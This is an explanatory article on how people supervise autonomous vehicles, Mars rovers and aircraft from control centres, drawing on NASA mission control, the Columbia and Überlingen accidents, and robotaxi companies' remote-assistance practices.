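# Human control centres for autonomous vehicles, drones and robots, and what mission control and aviation teach about them

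## What a control centre does and what "assured autonomy" means

A control centre is a room from which people watch, advise or command machines elsewhere. Space agencies and air traffic services have run such rooms for decades, and the operators of driverless taxis, delivery drones, mine trucks and ships now run them too. Their machines are autonomous in the sense that onboard software decides from moment to moment how they move, with no driver or pilot inside. Engineers, psychologists, regulators and the companies themselves disagree about how much the people in the room add to safety.

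In *Fleet response* (2024), the American robotaxi company Waymo describes how its remote staff help its driverless cars. For example, a car may come to roadworks where the cones stand in an odd pattern, and its software cannot tell whether they close a lane or only shift it sideways. The car sends a question to a control centre, asking which lane the cones close. Someone there answers after looking at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected. They can also rewind the video. The car need not stop while it waits, and its software keeps working on the problem, usually solving it without help.

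The automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive the car. The person who answers is a remote operator, meaning anyone in a control centre who deals with a machine, whatever powers they have over it.

### Watching, advising and driving

Those powers vary widely. Monitoring means watching machines continuously to notice trouble they have not reported. Remote assistance means answering a machine's question or suggesting a path while the machine keeps control of its own movement, as with the cones. Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle from a distance in real time. A remote driver constantly depends on low latency. Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and its execution.

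When an operator draws a path and the car follows it, it is not obvious whether the operator is assisting or driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software. Driving software senses (it finds and labels the objects around the car and predicts their movement), then plans (it picks a manoeuvre, a path and a speed), then acts (it sends commands to steering, throttle and brakes). Input at the sensing or planning stage is assistance, because the software still has to turn it into motion. Input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. The operator's equipment doesn't determine whether input counts as assistance or driving. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an operator with a steering wheel and pedals shows that he would drive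 on over a dark patch in the road, but he is assisting, because the software takes this only as information that the patch is a shadow.

Companies differ on whether they permit remote driving. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that it rules out remote driving altogether (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla told him that it allows remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

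An operator's advice can carry as much risk as steering the car. Suppose the operator tells the car that a stretch of road is clear, although the software has detected an object there. The car may then ignore the object and leave the conditions it was designed for. Shi and colleagues hold that its collision avoidance is no longer reliable in that case and that the operator must watch continuously. Philip Koopman, who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, makes a related complaint about the vocabulary. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he calls Waymo's assistants drivers "in a very real sense", while granting that they do not fully operate the car from afar.

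Shi and colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, since nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and what to do about it. It still needs its own name, because much depends on whether anyone does it. *Advice, not control* (2026) says that Waymo's assistants answer requests and do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. Yet on a help page for passengers, Waymo promises that "we monitor all of our active cars" and that it will send someone if a car cannot continue. Both statements can be true if software flags a stranded car and another team responds. Passengers learn very little from the word "monitored" unless they are also told who or what is monitoring the car, and for what purpose.

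A control centre therefore usually involves several roles. A fleet manager decides where vehicles go and coordinates the service. Remote operators deal with individual machines. Field staff travel to machines that nobody can help remotely. At Waymo, they drive the stranded car away manually.

A person is "in the loop" when the machine waits for their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" when it acts unless they stop it. In its letter to Markey, the robotaxi company Motional describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends the control centre a proposed plan, which an agent may approve or replace. The agent is in the loop for that manoeuvre, although the car will not carry out a plan if it detects a hazard. An operator who watches a fleet and can order any vehicle to halt is on the loop. Waymo's assistant with the cones fits neither description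 well, because the car does not wait for permission and the assistant is not watching for a reason to stop it.

### Where assurance comes from

Assured autonomy is autonomy backed by evidence, gathered before and during use, that it stays within stated safety limits. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), safety engineer John McDermid defines assurance as "justified confidence", and his account is useful for sorting the possible grounds for that confidence.

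People exercise some control before the machine goes into service, by deciding whether to let it operate. Its makers write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator often has to accept this case before the machine can operate.

Automatic limits provide more assurance while the machine is running. Stock exchanges suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range, and McDermid calls such a mechanism an automated off switch. Run-time assurance applies a similar idea to a moving machine, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over when the complex controller is about to break a safety limit. But a car at speed has to keep working until it reaches a minimal risk condition, the safest stable state it can reach by itself, such as parked at the roadside. This may take a car a few tens of seconds,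 while a ship may have to sail on for several days to reach port. McDermid thinks this is the hardest thing to assure, because the machine must operate safely despite the same faults that ended its normal operation.

Human supervision is the remaining ground, and McDermid sets three conditions for it. The supervisor needs enough time to understand what the machine is about to do, the skill to intervene (which fades without practice), and some knowledge that does not come from the machine. Without that independent knowledge, the control may be illusory, with the person "simply clicking 'OK'" to whatever the machine proposes. The cones show why this last condition is hard to meet. The three-dimensional drawing on the operator's screen is the software's interpretation of the street, so it cannot show an object that the software missed. The camera pictures can, but they also come from the car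 and stop if the connection fails.

McDermid argues that if the supervisor has no independent way of knowing when to step in, the system needs about as much assurance as one with an automated off switch and no supervisor. Adding a control centre therefore does not by itself lower the standard that the assurance case has to meet.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions

In the chapter *Assured Autonomy and Control Centers* (2022) of his book *Human-Centered AI*, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposes supervised autonomy, in which people operate highly automated systems through control panels and control centres. He thinks assured autonomy is the wrong goal if it means machines acting alone. His examples are NASA, utilities, the military and air traffic control, where software does much of the work but operators have a clear idea of what will happen next.

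In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation, from full human control to full computer autonomy. Near the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves; one level up, the person has a limited time to veto it. "In the loop" and "on the loop" are thus neighbouring levels on the same scale. The six levels of driving automation from SAE, the engineering standards body, follow the same pattern. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that such scales treat every gain in automation as a loss of human control and make full autonomy look like the goal. Sheridan had some sympathy with this objection. In 2000, he expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels, and with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens he split automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it,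 deciding, acting), each of which a designer could automate to a different degree. Shneiderman considers this an improvement but thinks it conveys the same underlying message.

He puts automation on one axis and human control on the other. Airbags and pacemakers have much automation and little human control, since there is no time for any. Playing the piano is the reverse. A phone camera has plenty of both, because it sets focus and exposure while the user frames the picture and can override the focus with a touch. Shneiderman works the scheme through for pumps that give pain relief to hospital patients:

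| | Little human control | Much human control |
|---|---|---|
| Little automation | A drip delivers a fixed dose at regular intervals | The patient squeezes a trigger; a lock blocks the next dose for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total |
| Much automation | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors | The patient squeezes a trigger, software adjusts the dose and prevents an overdose, and a hospital control centre watches hundreds of pumps |

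The control centre in the last design handles power failures, reviews the records and collects data for the next model of pump. Shneiderman imagines similar regional centres for roads, modelled on air traffic control, that would manage the flow of thousands of cars, track near misses and adjust speeds to the weather. He thinks the self-driving cars of 2020 had high automation but too little human control.

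Human control and automation can both be high at once, and this seems to be mostly because the person and the machine control different things. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) refers to time frames of control. A Mars rover steers around obstacles by itself, while people on Earth choose its destinations and deal with broken equipment. This explanation is persuasive, but the older scale, on which more automation means less human control, still applies to any single decision at a single moment, such as whether a vehicle brakes by itself or waits for a person.

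*Why we need human-centered AI* (The Next Web, 2022) summarises what the proposal requires of a control room. Operators need displays that show what is happening and what will happen next, extensive feedback on each action they take, and an audit trail from which investigators can reconstruct events. Shneiderman cites as a warning the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. The manual did not mention the system, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people. Better displays address that kind of hidden automation, but it is less clear whether they would help the operator with the cones, who can advise the car but not compel it. That operator has little control over the car's movement and rather more over whether the trip continues. The chart has one axis for both, and Shneiderman admits that objective measures of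 control and autonomy have yet to be developed.

### The case for no supervisor, and the case against supervisors

Many developers reject the premise. They hold that a machine whose safety depends on a distant person is not ready for use, and that the control centre exists to keep the service moving. Aurora has made this a safety requirement. According to Interiano, if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should be no less safe, and would for instance pull off the freeway. The argument from time is strong, because a remote answer takes seconds and a collision may leave less than that. Connections also fail, so the machine must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. Shneiderman accepts the same reasoning for airbags.

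The argument holds only if the machine is that good, and outsiders see little proof that it is. Aurora declined to tell Senator Markey how often its trucks request help. The companies all claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office reports that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The roboticist Robin Murphy has proposed a law, which Shneiderman cites with approval, that robots in use always fall short of the autonomy their designers intended, leaving people to deal with the shortfall without good means of coordinating with the machine.

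Other critics doubt that people can supervise automation well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983, and many researchers have since found that watching an automatic system can take more effort than expected and often goes badly. McDermid notes evidence that people may lose concentration and may be unwilling to overrule a technology they have learnt to trust. Shneiderman concedes that fading skills and wandering attention remain difficult problems, though he expects good design to help with vigilance. A friendly reviewer in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) wished he had drawn more on recent research in that field.

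The two doubts can support each other. Someone who thinks people supervise badly has reason to want machines that need no supervisor and, until those exist, to distrust the ones on the road. Better software does not obviously make supervision easier. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* argues that operators of more capable systems will step in less often, but that the decisions left to them will probably be harder and more urgent.

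## Spacecraft mission control

NASA is the first example Shneiderman gives of an organisation that runs highly automated machines from a distance. It has also let researchers sit beside its controllers, so there is good evidence of how they work. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, 1999) draws on more than 130 hours of observation in Houston, during parts of four shuttle flights and 27 simulations.

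The flight director makes the final decision on everything that happens in flight. About sixteen controllers sit in a "front room", each looking after one system of the spacecraft, such as its electrical supply. Each has support staff in a back room who watch more detailed data on narrower subjects. The controller for mechanical systems, for example, could call on separate specialists in the escape hatch and in the crew's tools. Only one controller, called CAPCOM (short for capsule communicator), talks to the astronauts. CAPCOM is also an astronaut and sits beside the flight director. NASA still describes CAPCOM as the sole voice to the crew.

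Everyone talks over voice loops, which are audio channels that many people can hear at once. A controller usually listens to at least four. Anyone may listen to any loop, but each person may speak on only a few. The flight director and CAPCOM could turn and talk to each other, but they mostly use their headsets so that the rest of the room can hear. When the mechanical controller reported a hydraulic leak on one flight, many of the other controllers immediately tuned in to that controller's back-room loop. When they were asked soon afterwards how cutting the flight from seven days to three would affect their own systems, they had already begun to work it out.

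The team also has time to diagnose problems, at least in orbit. On another flight, the pressure in a fuel line behaved oddly. Over several days, controllers and the engineers who had designed the systems came up with nineteen possible explanations, including a fuel leak that would start a fire on re-entry. They settled on the explanation that water had frozen in the line and thawed, and the problem barely disturbed the flight.

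### Shift handover

A flight lasts longer than one shift, so controllers have to pass all this knowledge on to the next. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) compares how mission control does this with practice in nuclear power stations, a railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre. In Houston, the outgoing controller writes a one-paragraph summary in the console log. The incoming controller reads the recent entries, and the two then talk face to face for about ten minutes. They work side by side for the rest of an hour-long overlap, which gives the outgoing controller a chance to notice misunderstandings. None of the other workplaces routinely had such an overlap.

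Handover conversations include opinions as well as facts. One outgoing controller explained why his team wanted a leaking power unit switched off during re-entry, so that his successor could defend that view if anyone reopened the question. The incoming controller can also catch mistakes. Of 75 questions researchers counted in sixteen handovers, eight tested whether the other person was right ("Do you know that for sure?").

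*Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication* (Parke and Mishkin, 2005) cites a study of American air traffic control in which a quarter of operational errors came in the first fifteen minutes after one controller relieved another. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long each controller stays at the position. If each stayed for two hours, chance alone would put an eighth of the errors in those fifteen minutes. But the paper also reports similar findings from sawmills and oil rigs, so handover probably is a weak point.

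### Flight rules and the Apollo 11 alarms

Controllers, engineers and managers agree before launch how to respond to many foreseeable faults, and write these decisions down as flight rules. A rule specifies, for example, whether the flight continues, changes or ends if a certain pump or computer fails at a certain stage. The rules are there so that nobody has to weigh the risks for the first time with only seconds to decide.

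Rules only cover faults that somebody has thought of, and simulations help to find the others. A simulation supervisor invents failures and feeds them to a full team of controllers and astronauts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* describes the simulated failure that mattered most for Apollo 11. On 5 July 1969, eleven days before the launch, the supervisor Richard Koos set off computer alarm 1201 during a practice moon landing. Steve Bales, the guidance controller, could not work out what it meant and mistakenly aborted the landing, though it could have continued. Koos reprimanded Bales and the flight director, Gene Kranz, and the next day he gave the team four more hours of practice on program alarms.

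Bales and his back-room specialist, Jack Garman, then went through the computer's alarms and decided which ones required an abort. Garman wrote out the list by hand. Monash Lens' *Koos control* credits Kranz with the idea for the list, while *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call* says Bales asked Garman for it.

On 20 July, about five minutes into the real descent, the lander's computer showed a 1202 alarm. Neil Armstrong asked what it meant. Garman's list classed it as harmless if the computer otherwise kept working, and Bales could see that his data were still good, so he called "Go". In Heraeus' *The moon landing's moment of truth*, Bales recalls that CAPCOM Charlie Duke told the crew at once instead of waiting for the flight director as he normally would. In Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11*, Michael Collins, who was in orbit overhead,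 says he was still looking for the number in his own checklist when Houston answered. A second 1202 followed two minutes later and a 1201 forty seconds after that, and Bales gave the same answer each time.

The alarms meant that the computer was overloaded and was dropping low-priority tasks to protect the important ones. Discover's *Apollo 11's "1202 Alarm" Explained* traces the overload to a radar that the crew had switched on in case they had to abort. The automatic safeguard on board was working, and the people on the ground decided to leave it alone. They could decide in seconds because they had worked out how to respond two weeks earlier. They were also lucky that Koos had picked an alarm of the same type for the simulation, although a list of every alarm depended less on luck.

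### Columbia

In 2003 NASA misjudged a warning that it had more than two weeks to examine. On 16 January, 81.7 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches (69 cm) long broke off the external fuel tank. According to NASA (2013), it struck the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, the shuttle broke up, and its seven astronauts died.

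The day after launch, engineers who had reviewed the launch film emailed a report of the foam strike, with video clips, around NASA and its contractors. Nobody knew how badly the foam had damaged the wing, but images from military satellites or telescopes might have shown it. An excerpt from the accident board's report published by Spaceflight Now lists three requests for such images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. One request went to the shuttle manager Wayne Hale, who knew the procedure from his time as a flight director and agreed to look into it.

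None of the three requests produced a picture. Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, reported that the leader of the mission management team, which oversees a flight and ranks above the flight director, did not know about any of them. NASA withdrew one request, and a senior official at headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency. Much of the discussion took place by email, where colleagues could not overhear something odd and join in, as they can on a voice loop.

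Poor communication was only part of the problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) notes that the shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. The tank shed foam anyway, and earlier shuttles had returned safely after being hit. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes what followed with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal because nothing terrible has come of it. Managers were also under pressure to deliver a part of the space station by a fixed date. As a result, although the usual practice was to require proof that the shuttle was safe, the engineers who wanted images had to prove that it was unsafe, which they could hardly do without the images.

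The safety staff should have objected, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), they often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when the tools to do better were available.

In both 1969 and 2003, controllers or managers decided that a warning sign did not require a change of plan. Bales and Garman had worked out why a 1202 alarm was tolerable and could check that the necessary conditions held. The managers in 2003 relied mostly on the fact that earlier foam strikes had not destroyed a shuttle. Columbia's experts needed the authority to order the photographs before they could prove that there was damage. Adding more experts would probably not have saved the shuttle, because there were already plenty and some of them had asked the right question.

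### A day on Mars

Unlike shuttle controllers, the people who run Mars rovers have no crew to talk to, and a signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to arrive, according to *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026). That delay rules out remote driving, which on Earth gets difficult at delays of well under a second. Operators instead send a plan, the rover carries it out alone, and they learn the results later.

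Parke and Mishkin describe the daily cycle for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004:

1. In the Martian afternoon, the rover sends its data, and engineers assess its condition.
2. About 66 scientists and engineers meet for two hours to decide what it should do the next day.
3. A second shift turns the decision into a detailed plan and commands, and gets the plan approved.
4. A third shift takes over in an hour-long meeting, where people who did not write the plan review it again.
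5. After a final approval, the team transmits the commands, and the rover carries them out.

At first this took about 18 hours and three shifts, and the roughly 300 people supporting the two rovers lived on Martian time, in which a day lasts 24 hours and 40 minutes. Experience and better software later shortened the process.

While the rover is on its own, it relies on fault protection, which is software that stops an activity when a reading passes a set limit. For more serious trouble, spacecraft have a safe mode, their version of a minimal risk condition. In safe mode, the spacecraft stops its planned work, switches off nonessential systems, keeps itself powered and warm, and waits for instructions.

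People have to choose the limits, and setting them too tight wastes days. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples from Perseverance, the rover that landed in 2021. Its arm once stopped because a sideways force exceeded the limit by one newton, about the weight of a small apple. After two similar stops, the team worked out new limits for that movement that still kept the forces within what the arm's structure can bear.

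Operators sometimes turn off a protection. Perseverance measures its progress by comparing successive pictures of the ground, and in late 2024 it reached terrain so bland that the method kept failing. A stretch of 75 metres produced 34 failures, 42 per cent of all those in the mission up to December 2025, and two drives stopped early. For the third drive, the planners disabled the standard protection and substituted their own check, which required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because, according to the design specifications, the rover could still free itself after its wheels had turned that far without moving it forward. The ground was also firm. The failures continued for 26 metres, until the terrain became less bland.

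The planners also decided to disregard a warning, but their decision looks much more like the one in 1969 than the one in 2003. They had a specific reason to think the warning was harmless, and they left a safeguard in place in case they were wrong.

Fault protection also affects which risks people accept. In July 2025 the scientists wanted to grind the surface of a rock so small that it might move under the drill. The engineers decided that this would trip a limit and halt the work rather than damage the rover, so they went ahead. The worst likely outcome was a day or more of recovery work, and a stopped rover would not be in anyone's way. The rock did slide and the arm stopped, but by then the drill had ground enough of the surface to be useful.

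### Autonomous driving and the drives planned by AI

Perseverance steers around obstacles between waypoints, the fixed points where it begins following new instructions. Its planners usually set these no more than 100 metres apart. *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* (Landymore, 2025) reports that the rover's navigation software looks for hazards up to 50 feet (15 metres) ahead. On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, farther than any rover had driven in a Martian day, including 403 metres in its hazard-avoiding mode.

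NASA often says that Perseverance has done more than 90 per cent of its driving autonomously. Maimone and colleagues repeat this figure, but their own breakdown, up to December 2025, puts 75 per cent of the distance in the hazard-avoiding mode and another 23 per cent in a mode where the rover followed the path sent from Earth. They do not explain the difference, and 75 per cent is the safer figure for driving in which the rover chose its own way round obstacles. Both figures are far above the roughly 5 per cent that Leong (2026), in *NASA Mars Rover Sets Record That Was 15 Years In The Making*, gives for Spirit and Opportunity.

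People gave the software this freedom gradually. When Perseverance landed, it could not drive itself onto slopes steeper than 16 degrees. In the spring of 2024, steep and rocky ground prevented any autonomous driving for two months. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that the team ran thousands of simulations before raising the tilt limit to 24 degrees. The rover can now also work out its position by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. The processor that does this has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a result only if two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. In 2025, engineers could not finish testing some new driving features because the motors of the test rover on Earth were being used in an endurance trial, so they sent the software to Mars with those features switched off. On 11 October 2026, Perseverance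 passed 45.22 kilometres, a record for any vehicle on another world.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Mars rover Perseverance followed routes planned by generative AI for the first time. JPL, which runs the rover for NASA, described the drives in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, analysed images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and set the waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, using its usual navigation software to travel between waypoints.

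Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers reviewed the AI's plans and made minor changes, so JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" is true of the first draft at most. The drivers adjusted the route at a narrow corridor because ground-level pictures, which the model had not seen, showed the sand ripples beside it more clearly. Before sending any commands to Mars, the engineers also ran them through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. After the second drive, rover planners could use a visualisation to study why the rover had chosen one path over another.

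The review met McDermid's condition that a supervisor should know something the machine does not. It also happened before the rover moved, and the planners could take as much time as they needed. Two drives are too few to show how often the model would make a dangerous mistake, and neither organisation reports a comparison with routes that people drew for the same ground. The engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. In October 2026 Verma wrote that the team was still exploring generative AI for proposing routes, so using AI this way does not seem to have become routine.

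### From one machine to a fleet

Shorter planning would help JPL, which has lost staff. Up to 60 engineers have looked after Perseverance's driving, arm, sampling and mechanisms, but 25 of them left between September 2024 and December 2025, and the laboratory replaced only 40 per cent of its losses because of budget cuts. Even so, mission control assigns far more experts to this one rover than a fleet centre could assign to any car. In a fleet centre, one person looks after many vehicles, because driverless taxis would make little commercial sense otherwise.

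Written rules and simulations should transfer well to fleets of cars, and may be even more useful there. Thousands of cars run the same software, so a company that works out what one puzzling alarm means can apply the answer to all of them. It can also use simulations to rehearse a rare fault before it happens on a road. A wrong rule would affect every car too, which is a reason to test each rule as carefully as NASA tests a change to a rover's limits.

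The shared knowledge of the front room is harder to reproduce. A shuttle controller spent a whole shift with one spacecraft and had an hour's overlap with the previous controller. A remote operator who answers a question from a car may never have seen that car before. Patterson and Woods (2001), in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, studied a milder version of this problem because control rooms were considering using smaller crews in quiet periods and keeping experts on call for emergencies. They found that controllers who had missed updates could be unprepared for what came next. For this reason, mission control gave its on-call staff a fifteen-minute briefing every day. An operator who answers requests from a fleet is effectively always on call, and the only briefing is what the car sends to the screen. Waymo lets operators rewind the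 video, which helps, but they learn much less from it than they would from a colleague's account of what has gone wrong so far and how the last shift interpreted it.

Operators of road vehicles also have much less time. The rover's planners could spend most of a day preparing a drive because the rover stayed parked while they worked. A car in traffic can stop too, but it may block a lane or an ambulance, so its operator can be under pressure to respond quickly even when the car is stopped, its safest state.

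The lesson of Columbia may apply more strongly to fleets than to spacecraft. The shuttle flew only a few times a year, yet its managers got used to foam strikes. A large fleet can produce the same small anomaly hundreds of times a week without an accident, and each operator sees only a few of the cases. Somebody has to collect these cases and have the authority to take cars off the road while engineers investigate. A flight director can make that kind of decision during a flight, but a remote assistant who can only advise one car at a time can't make it for a fleet.

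## Air traffic control and airline dispatch

Air traffic control is a closer precedent for a fleet than mission control, where a roomful of specialists looks after one spacecraft. An air traffic controller looks after many aircraft at once, from different airlines, and knows little about the condition of any of them. However, every airliner has pilots on board, who fly it while the controller tells them where to go.

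Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace with set boundaries and often a floor and a ceiling. At the Swiss centre in Zurich, two controllers normally share a sector. One talks to the pilots, while the other plans ahead and checks that aircraft will be far enough apart when they cross the boundary.

The minimum distance between aircraft depends on the place and the equipment. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report on a collision near Überlingen, Zurich's controllers normally kept aircraft 5 nautical miles (9 km) apart on radar. When part of the radar system was off, the minimum rose to 7 nautical miles (13 km). Aircraft closer than this must fly at different heights, usually at least 1,000 feet (300 metres) apart. Two aircraft at the minimum distance are in no immediate danger. The margin gives the controller time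 to notice a mistake and the crews time to correct it, so it has to grow when the controller has poorer information.

When an aircraft reaches the edge of a sector, the controller gives the crew the next radio frequency and hands responsibility to the next controller. Crews repeat important instructions back, and the controller listens for errors such as a misheard number. A crew can pass this check, called a readback, and still be unable to carry out the instruction.

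### Limiting demand

A controller can follow only a limited number of aircraft, and air traffic services try to act before a sector reaches that limit. A supervisor can split a busy sector or job between two people and merge the parts again when traffic drops. At night, Zurich ran its whole airspace as one sector. The drawback of splitting is that the two controllers then have to coordinate. One controller at Reagan National Airport in Washington told investigators that he preferred to combine two positions in quiet periods because it spared him that coordination and gave him a fuller picture.

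Traffic managers can also reduce the flow into a sector by setting a minimum distance between successive arrivals, capping the number of arrivals per hour, or holding flights on the ground at their departure airports. Delaying an aircraft at the gate saves controllers from having to manage it in a holding pattern.

These limits work only if somebody is willing to set them low enough. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington collision of January 2025, describes a cap that was too high. Reagan National accepted 36 arrivals an hour in good weather when aircraft were landing towards the north. In May 2023, the approach control centre that feeds the airport asked to reduce this to 32 because the main runway was saturated. Airlines had switched to larger aircraft that could not always use the shorter runways.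 The tower's operations manager told investigators that district management called the request "too political". Three weeks after the collision, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, cut the rate to 30.

The airport also had a legal limit of 67 take-offs and landings an hour. Controllers said airlines often bunched their flights into the last half of one hour and the first half of the next, which kept them within the limit but still produced a surge.

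Spacing was another long-standing problem. Tower controllers wanted 4 miles between arrivals so that departing aircraft could use the gaps. An FAA review found that 90 per cent of arrivals had this spacing when the approach centre handed them over, but only 60 per cent still had it at the runway. To get 4 miles at the runway, the approach centre would have had to deliver 5. It had little airspace to hold the aircraft this would have delayed, so it sent them to the tower anyway.

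A robotaxi company should find this easier, because it controls both the number of cars and the number of staff. Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, described a version of flow control in its letter to Senator Markey. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. But withholding cars only prevents new trips. If something goes wrong across a whole city, the cars already on the road can all need help at once, so the limit on cars has to leave enough spare staff capacity to handle that.

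### Conflict alerts and collision avoidance

Two automatic systems back up the controller. Ground software follows the radar tracks and warns the controller when two aircraft are about to come too close. Airliners also carry the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works without help from the ground.

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. From the replies, it calculates their distance and height and how soon they will be at their closest. It then warns the crew in stages:

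1. A traffic advisory, spoken as "traffic, traffic", prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready to act.
2. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory commands the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".
3. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and starts the manoeuvre within five seconds, and the crew reports it to the controller.
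4. If that is not enough, TCAS can call for a faster climb or descent, or under strict conditions reverse the direction.

The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, calls the collision avoidance system TCAS a "last line of defence". TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when ordinary separation has already failed, and a crew that stopped to consult the controller could use up the time it needed to avoid the other aircraft.

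### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet on its way to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet on its way to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet under Zurich's control. The controller was handling only these two aircraft and a delayed Airbus about to land at Friedrichshafen.

The controller, however, was covering two positions. His colleague had gone to rest about twenty minutes before the collision, as controllers on the night shift had done for years with management's knowledge. The Airbus was on a different frequency from the other two aircraft, so he had to move between two workstations, whose radar screens showed the airspace at different scales.

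Technicians were also reorganising the sectors in the centre's computers that night. Their work had disabled the visual conflict alert, and the controller's screen did not show that it was off. The work had also cut off the main telephone lines, and the backup telephone had a fault, so he could not reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. The centre had put three extra people in the control room because of the work, including a manager who was supposed to support him, but nobody had told him what they were there for.

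Controllers in Karlsruhe, just across the border, received their own conflict alert about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They did not warn the crews directly on the emergency frequency because the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict with 43 seconds left. BFU reconstructed what followed from the radio, flight and TCAS recordings:

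| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet | | |
| 36 | | TCAS: "climb"; the crew is starting to descend | TCAS: "descend"; the crew obeys |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges it and keeps descending | |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
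| 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | Crew reports a TCAS descent |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A copilot with no duties on the Tupolev's flight had pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller saw the Tupolev descending and then turned back to the Airbus, which had called him twice. The audible conflict alert in Zurich still worked and went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it.

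Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its cruising height when the two aircraft met, so it would have passed well beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS commanded, the aircraft would have moved apart even faster. TCAS could not resolve the contradiction by reversing its commands, because a reversal required the aircraft to be already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending almost together.

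Each crew did roughly what its instructions led it to do, so it would be unfair to put this down to indiscipline in the Tupolev's crew. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, and the international rules let pilots use their own judgement. The Boeing's operator had trained its pilots from a clearer American document.

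Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots should have to obey a TCAS resolution advisory whatever the controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, later adopted this rule, with an exception for cases where obeying would endanger the aircraft. Controllers already had a rule not to interfere once a pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but it depends on the controller hearing the report. In Zurich, the report came 23 seconds after the advisory and coincided with a call from the Airbus on the other frequency. BFU therefore also recommended that aircraft send resolution advisories to the ground automatically.

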